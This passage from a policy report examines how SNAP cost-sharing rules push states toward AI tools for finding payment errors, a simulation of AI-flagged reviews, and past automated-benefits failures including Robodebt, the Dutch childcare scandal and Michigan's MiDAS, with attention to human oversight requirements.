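| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

A state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year would save $100 million a year by lowering its error rate from 10.1 to 9.9 percent, but would save nothing more by lowering it further to 8.1 percent. States just above a threshold therefore have the most to gain from a small improvement.

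Cost sharing begins on 1 October 2027 under current law. The first year's share depends on the lower of a state's error rates for fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The law gives states with the highest error rates more time. A rate of at least 13.33 percent in fiscal year 2025 postpones the start to October 2028, and the same rate or higher in fiscal year 2026 postpones it to October 2029.

Congress may delay the start of cost sharing for everyone. On 6 December 2026, leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released a farm bill that would postpone it until fiscal year 2030, which begins in October 2029, according to *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026). The bill had not become law by the following day. The House Freedom Caucus, a conservative group, opposed the delay, according to *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share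 for nutrition assistance* (Times Republican, 2026).

H.R. 1 also raised states' share of SNAP's administrative costs from about half to 75 percent, starting in October 2026. If employing a caseworker costs $80,000 a year, the state now pays $60,000 instead of $40,000, which makes software that saves staff time more attractive.

These two changes largely explain why most agencies in APHSA's survey reported interest in AI, and why states such as Michigan have put money into it. A state would have reason to buy a tool that lowered its payment error rate even if the tool made its caseworkers' days longer.

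The law imposes no similar cost on states for wrongful denials. FRAC points out that USDA paid bonuses to states that performed well, including those with low case and procedural error rates, until Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018. States with above-average case and procedural error rates must still submit improvement plans. But a state worried about its payment error rate can reduce it by asking for more documents, and that rate does not count eligible people who fail to produce them.

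SNAP participation has fallen sharply since H.R. 1 passed. Arizona's caseload fell by half between January 2025 and February 2026. FRAC blames the pressure to cut payment errors, but the law also tightened the eligibility rules, so some people lost benefits because they no longer qualified. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* argues that the declines are too large for the new rules to explain fully, and suggests that children, older people and people with disabilities whom those rules did not target have also lost benefits. Neither organization shows how much software contributed to the declines.

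### A simulation of AI flags

AI tools might reduce payment errors without refusing anyone, by helping staff find mistakes in claims they are about to pay. Chohlas-Wood simulated this in November 2026 using federal audit data. In the tested design, a caseworker decides each claim, and an experienced reviewer checks some of them before the state issues money.

States have two main ways to choose which claims to check. A statistical risk model ranks claims by how likely they are to contain an error but does not show where the error is. A language model would read the whole file and flag specific discrepancies, such as a pay stub that does not match the wages the caseworker entered, but it could not flag income from a job the household never mentioned.

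No such language model took part in the simulation. Chohlas-Wood assumed how well one would work and applied those assumptions to errors that auditors had already found:

| Assumption | Ordinary check after a risk score | Check of an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer examines | One part of a case, such as earned income | One specific discrepancy |
| Time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% |

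The model would flag 80 percent of the errors visible in the file, and 80 percent of its flags would be correct. In the combined approach, reviewers check all the flags, starting with the riskiest claims, and then search unflagged claims.

Of the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia, 27 began with a simulated error rate of at least 6 percent. Combining risk scores with AI flags brought 26 of them below that level, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combination and risk scores alone brought the rate below 6 percent, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time. The reviews generally cost far less than even the smallest payment a state would owe under the cost-sharing law.

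California and Massachusetts show why the results varied. In California, AI flags alone quickly brought the error rate below 6 percent, while using risk scores took about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of errors the AI could detect while the rate was still too high, so they also had to search unflagged claims.

Much of the advantage of AI flags follows from the assumptions. In an hour, a reviewer can check 12 flags, of which about 9.6 point to real errors, and she corrects about 7.7 of those. In the same time, she can make six ordinary checks, each of one part of a case. If one in five of those parts contains an error, she corrects about 0.6 errors. If only one flag in five were right, AI flags would still be roughly three times as productive as ordinary checks, but the savings would be much smaller than in the main results.

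Chohlas-Wood varied many of the other assumptions, including how long the checks take and how good the risk scores are. The combined approach remained cheaper than risk scores alone in most places where both worked. When states used flags alone, between 14 and 27 jurisdictions fell below 6 percent, depending on which errors the AI could detect. These tests did not vary the share of flags that are right, which is probably what an agency most needs to measure before buying a tool.

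The savings also leave out the cost of building the system and connecting it to a state's existing software. The public audit files omit households that turned out to be ineligible, so the simulated error rates started a few percentage points below the official ones, and reaching 6 percent would be harder in practice.

States do not necessarily need AI to reduce payment errors. Chohlas-Wood describes a state that expected to cut its payment error rate by about 25 percent using three simple rules for choosing which claims to check. Its experienced caseworkers took under five minutes per claim to check income. A trial of AI flags should compare them with a simple method like this as well as with a statistical model.

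The simulation is a good reason to run such a trial, and its design keeps a person in charge of every correction, but it does not show what would happen to claimants. Chohlas-Wood warns that extra checks could delay benefits and that false flags could lead to burdensome document requests. A trial should therefore record waiting times and procedural denials as well as payment errors.

An agency could also use the same tool to check refusals before sending them. Harmon's pay stubs contradict the wage database, which is the kind of discrepancy the tool would look for. But correcting her wrongful denial would not lower the state's payment error rate, so the cost-sharing law gives the state no financial reason to include refused claims in the trial.

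## Inquiries and court cases after systems failed

When an automated system does enough damage, an inquiry or a court can make officials hand over their emails and testify about what they knew. This evidence can show whether caseworkers who seemed content with the system had tried to complain about it. Three well-documented failures are Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and MiDAS, the software that Michigan used to find fraud in unemployment claims.

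Governments hold inquiries only into systems that have failed, so these cases can show how harm stays hidden inside an agency but not how often that happens. Inquiries also tend to hear from staff who objected, because staff who accepted wrong results have little to gain by coming forward.

### Averaged income in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings that people on benefits reported with those that employers reported to the tax office. When the figures differed, a compliance officer, a caseworker who decides whether someone owes money back, would look at the file, contact the person and, if necessary, get information from the employer.

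Robodebt replaced most of this work from 2015. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection of passages from the official inquiry by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, describes the process. The department asked the person to explain the discrepancy online. If she did not reply, or could not back up her explanation, software spread her earnings evenly over the fortnights under review. Where the average was higher than her benefit allowed, the software treated the difference as an overpayment.

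Suppose Priya, an invented claimant, earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 and gives the whole year as the period of employment. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and attributes $1,000 of earnings to every fortnight she was on benefits. She must now repay benefits she was entitled to, unless she can find payslips that may be five years old.

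Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady incomes, and the department had used it occasionally before, often with the claimant's agreement. But the law required the department to assess income fortnight by fortnight, and many claimants had irregular work. In 2014 the department's analysis found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amount calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That should have been enough to stop the project, even though the figure does not measure how large the differences were.

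The first version of the Robodebt scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments. In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based only on averaged income. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a later government's figure of more than 500,000 victims.

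### What happened to the warnings about Robodebt

In a message from early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). She had raised her concerns with her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then took them to her director. Early in 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that the head failed to engage with what she said.

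In January 2017 another employee told a journalist that officers were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence that claimants or employers had already supplied. The minister dictated a reply within 15 minutes of hearing about the employee's account, but the reply did not address incorrect debts. The department publicly dismissed the employee's claims but added a manual check before the software could average anyone's income. The Royal Commission took the new check as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

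Other frontline staff told the Royal Commission anonymously that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal (Johnson, 2023, *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*). They wrote years after the government had conceded that it was illegal, so some may remember being more certain than they were. Taylor's emails are better evidence because she wrote them at the time.

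Warnings from more senior people were no more effective. In 2014 and early 2015, lawyers and policy officials in a separate department, Social Services, advised that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not explicitly mention averaging, and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. In a pilot in May and June 2015, about 60 percent of people did not respond to the department, so most debts would be based on averages. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but a manager blocked it. Throughout 2016, briefings to the minister left out the staff's concerns and reported record numbers of completed reviews.

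The scheme also passed an outside check in April 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the original proposal. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, and concluded that it lacked the admissible evidence to prove criminal offences against the two officials.

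This complicates the idea, suggested by the interviews in Chile, that officials can reasonably trust software they don't understand because they know auditors have examined it. An Australian caseworker who trusted Robodebt in mid-2017 because the Ombudsman had approved it would have been wrong, even though the reason was sensible.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" when agencies design new programs and a process for managers to respond to staff feedback. Taylor had people to write to, but she needed someone with the authority to stop the debts and a duty to answer her.

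### Dutch parents and the all-or-nothing rule

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, having officials handle the files did not protect parents. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked parents' entitlement afterwards. Software helped choose whom to check, and Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) lists dual nationality among the risk factors. Officials then applied a very harsh reading of the law, under which parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs could lose the entire year's benefit.

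Suppose a year of childcare costs €11,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parent pays €1,000. If she can prove only €800 of her share, a proportionate rule would reclaim about €180, but under the all-or-nothing rule she owes €10,000. A caseworker applying that rule by hand would have reached the same unjust result as a computer.

The authority accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The law behind the scheme dates from 2005, and the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of it only in October 2019. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed lawmakers, the government and the courts. It found that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes, and that the prospect of recovering money gave agencies an incentive to look for fraud where there was none.

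Dutch News' *Renske Leijten* (2020) reports that Leijten, a member of parliament, said rank-and-file civil servants at the tax authority knew what was happening to parents and gave warnings that nobody heeded. Her account needs support from documents because she was a leading campaigner for the families.

The best-known document is a memo by Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the authority. In March 2017, just after the court had ruled against the authority in one group of cases, she wrote that the authority had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. It went on fighting parents in court for years. According to a government document from Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official publications service, the head of the benefits directorate indicated in 2017 that the directorate had already dealt with some of the memo's points and, for instance, no longer suspended childcare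 benefit in the way Palmen criticized. That change may have protected new claimants, but it did not help parents who already had a debt.

Palmen gave legal advice and did not decide claims. We know much less about the officials who did, and some of them may have thought the rule was right. The 2021 experiment, in which Dutch civil servants were wary of an algorithm, took place after the scandal broke, so it does not show how these officials behaved.

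### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. When the system found a discrepancy in someone's claim, it sent a questionnaire, then applied coded rules to the response to reach a decision. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 federal appeals court ruling published by FindLaw, choosing certain multiple-choice answers or failing to return the form led to a finding of fraud.

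Michigan employers reported wages by quarter, and MiDAS also spread earnings evenly over time, much as Robodebt did. A man who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost his job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including those in which he claimed benefits. The agency's questionnaire might go to an old address, and if he didn't answer it, the system would find him guilty of fraud. With penalties, the agency could demand about five times the benefits in question.

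The system decided fraud cases without human backup until 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology, a trade publication. Some of the cases dated from as far back as 2007. In 2017 the state finished reviewing all the fraud findings from this period, which involved 49,910 people. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results for the cases in which nobody had appealed:

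| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

An often-quoted figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

The table suggests that investigators prevented some mistakes, but it can't show how many, because the cases they received may have differed from the start, with more signs of real fraud. Worryingly, the state later withdrew 44 percent of the findings that a person had supposedly looked at. The state said that most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. It was reviewing its own decisions, so it may have had an interest in describing them that way. Still, an honest overpayment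 is not fraud and does not carry the heavy penalty for fraud.

### What Michigan's staff knew

The main evidence about staff comes from a lawsuit by people accused through MiDAS. The *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quotes the state's specification, which required the software to decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". The older system had required human judgment, so the agency's removal of caseworkers from these decisions was deliberate.

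The head of the agency's policy unit, a lawyer, testified that he had advised against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The court could not tell from the record which of two directors had received it. The later director testified that she switched off automatic fraud decisions because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. If so, staff objections did lead to the change, but only after 22 months and tens of thousands of accusations. The opinion does not establish when staff first raised the problem.

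Some employees dealt every day with people accused of fraud but had no part in accusing them. The collections unit phoned people about their debts and took their calls. Its head testified that she did not know about the high error rate and had no power to stop a collection. Staff told callers who wanted to discuss the fraud finding to hang up and ring customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. The staff were well placed to notice that many callers were baffled by the accusation, but it was not their job to judge whether it was correct. Another unit assembled files so that the state could oppose writing off the debts of people who had gone bankrupt, and it did not check the fraud findings either.

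The appeals court ruled in 2023 that the policy head and the later director were immune from the suit, because no earlier case had clearly established that their actions were unconstitutional. The court did not decide whether the notices to claimants were lawful. In 2024 the state finalized a $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*. More than 1,000 people had declared bankruptcy because they could not pay.

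### Silent staff may have had no say

Some staff in these three cases never saw the automated decisions, so they couldn't show a preference by letting them stand. MiDAS made 40,195 findings without a caseworker. Robodebt's designers counted on removing compliance officers from most cases to achieve the promised savings. Indiana, whose automated counties lost so many SNAP recipients, had replaced local caseworkers with call centers, as Eubanks describes. An agency could still have described all its staff as having accepted the system, since the decisions kept going out.

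Taylor, Palmen and Michigan's policy head objected to the system, or to how their agency was using it, and were overruled or ignored. Their objections would be hard to find in ordinary records. Taylor kept working under the new process while complaining about it, so a manager who counted her completed reviews would have seen a productive employee. She left in July 2017, according to The Canberra Times, so a researcher who interviewed her office later that year would have missed her, just as an interviewer in Kungsbacka would have missed the social workers who resigned.

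Staff who accepted a system's result may have been showing a preference for it only if they could have departed from that result. The most likely examples are the Michigan investigators who let stand some 9,900 fraud findings that the state later reversed, but even they may have had other reasons. The court found evidence that a consulting firm had recommended encouraging employees to find fraud more often. According to a May 2014 report by the same firm, quoted in Government Technology, two staff members were handling one group of older cases, and the original documents were "often no longer available". Like the Los Angeles caseworkers who saw wrong suggestions from a chatbot, an investigator without those documents had nothing to compare the computer's result with, and she might have deferred to MiDAS while disliking it.

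In all three failures, the agency also counted a claimant's silence or lack of proof as evidence against them, which helps to explain why the harm stayed hidden for so long. It therefore treated cases as completed when people had moved, did not understand the letter or had lost their payslips. To staff, a high rate of non-response looked like a high rate of confirmed debts. A caseworker would have learned otherwise only by speaking to the people who had not replied.

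These cases do not show that automation always makes such errors more likely. When Australia used data matching earlier, software found discrepancies and officers investigated about 20,000 of them a year, without a comparable disaster. The Dutch rule was cruel whoever applied it. In Australia and Michigan, software and automatic letters let an agency make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times without the cooperation of staff who might have refused.

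### Michigan's AI reader for food assistance

Michigan now uses AI on SNAP cases, in a different department from the one that ran MiDAS. In March 2026, David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told a state senate subcommittee about a tool that reads case files line by line before the state issues benefits. News From The States' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the tool runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications. The department also uses software that reads pay stubs and other documents and enters the figures, which staff can then verify.

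According to early results from Knezek, the tool read 17,500 cases in three months, far more than staff could check by hand. In about 1,500 of them, it flagged more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, or roughly $100 per case. The results are promising for a state with a payment error rate of nearly 10 percent, but Knezek did not say how many of the potential errors staff confirmed, or how many were underpayments to families.

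The department says eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision and the tool only flags discrepancies for them. It says the tool runs inside the state's secure system and that staff do not use public chatbots to process cases. It also says applicants are told that the state may verify their information through data matching and review, but it did not say that they are told about the AI.

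This design is much safer than that of MiDAS, which issued accusations by itself. It resembles the arrangement that Chohlas-Wood simulated, in which software points to a specific discrepancy and a person checks it. Knezek's remark to the senators that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud" is less reassuring, because many payment errors are honest mistakes or the agency's own. MiDAS and the Dutch tax authority did much of their damage by treating mistakes as fraud.

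The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan learned of the tool from Knezek's testimony and requested records about it. Its attorney Phil Mayer asked what evidence the state had that the tool worked, and whether it made more mistakes on complicated applications or those from people whose first language is not English. He also asked whether the state had obtained federal approval before using it, and pointed out that the state has an incentive to deny benefits wrongly. The incentive exists because wrongful denials do not count towards the payment error rate. Nobody has shown that the tool has harmed a claimant.

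Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents low-income people, told News From The States that human reviewers need to know the limits of such tools to avoid deferring to them too much. The state could answer many of these concerns by publishing how often the flags are right and how often staff reject them, with separate figures for flags that would raise a family's benefit and those that would lower it.

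### Laws that require a person to decide

The Food and Nutrition Act requires states to use public employees to certify that households qualify for SNAP. These employees must be hired under merit rules, meaning for their ability rather than their political connections. Federal regulations reserve the interview and the eligibility decision for them, though contractors can collect documents and software can do the calculation. H.R. 1, the 2025 law that introduced cost sharing, left the Act's requirement in place. States cannot drop it unless Congress changes the law, and some members have proposed letting states with staff shortages use contractors.

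Unemployment insurance had similar protections, and Michigan violated them. State law required the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to have designated representatives examine claims and determine the facts, and the District Court observed that MiDAS was clearly not a designated representative. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not determine fraud. The agency's director replied that staff had searched the manuals and found no such limit. By then the agency had already switched off automated fraud determinations. Only trained staff have made these decisions since August 2015, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a legal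 settlement that includes the new practices.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is more specific about what the person overseeing a system should be able to do. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse a result. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. A separate article requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

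As passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Whether Article 14 already binds a benefits agency depends on whether that postponement became law in time.

Even when it applies, Article 14 will not cover much of the software that caseworkers use. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only carry out rules written by people. It would probably exclude an ordinary rules engine and the simple division that Robodebt used for averaging.

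### What a signature proves

MiDAS issued fraud accusations on forms that carried the agency director's name under the words "authorized by". She had not read the cases, and could not have, because there were tens of thousands. Her name meant that she was responsible for the agency's forms, but a claimant might easily have thought that someone had considered the evidence.

A caseworker can also accept a result without checking it. If Denise Harmon's caseworker sees "Failed" and presses "Accept", a public employee has decided the claim, as SNAP law requires. The record would be identical if the caseworker had spent twenty minutes comparing the pay stubs with the wage database. An official who accepts 200 results in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, enough to read it but not to check the documents behind it. Dutch student grants officials were in much the same position in the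 early 1980s.

Michigan's figures show how vague human involvement can be. In May 2017 the state's unemployment agency counted roughly 28,000 fraud cases with "some level of staff involvement". By August it counted 22,589 cases referred to an investigator, although the total number of cases under review had risen. The agency may have been counting different things, since "some level" could include anything from a full investigation to a clerk forwarding a file.

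Better evidence of review would include which documents the official opened, whether she contacted the claimant, and what she did when the file contradicted the system's result. An agency would also learn more from planted test files than from its override rate. If staff accept a planted denial that the pay stubs in the file plainly contradict, their signatures on other denials are weak evidence that anyone checked those cases.
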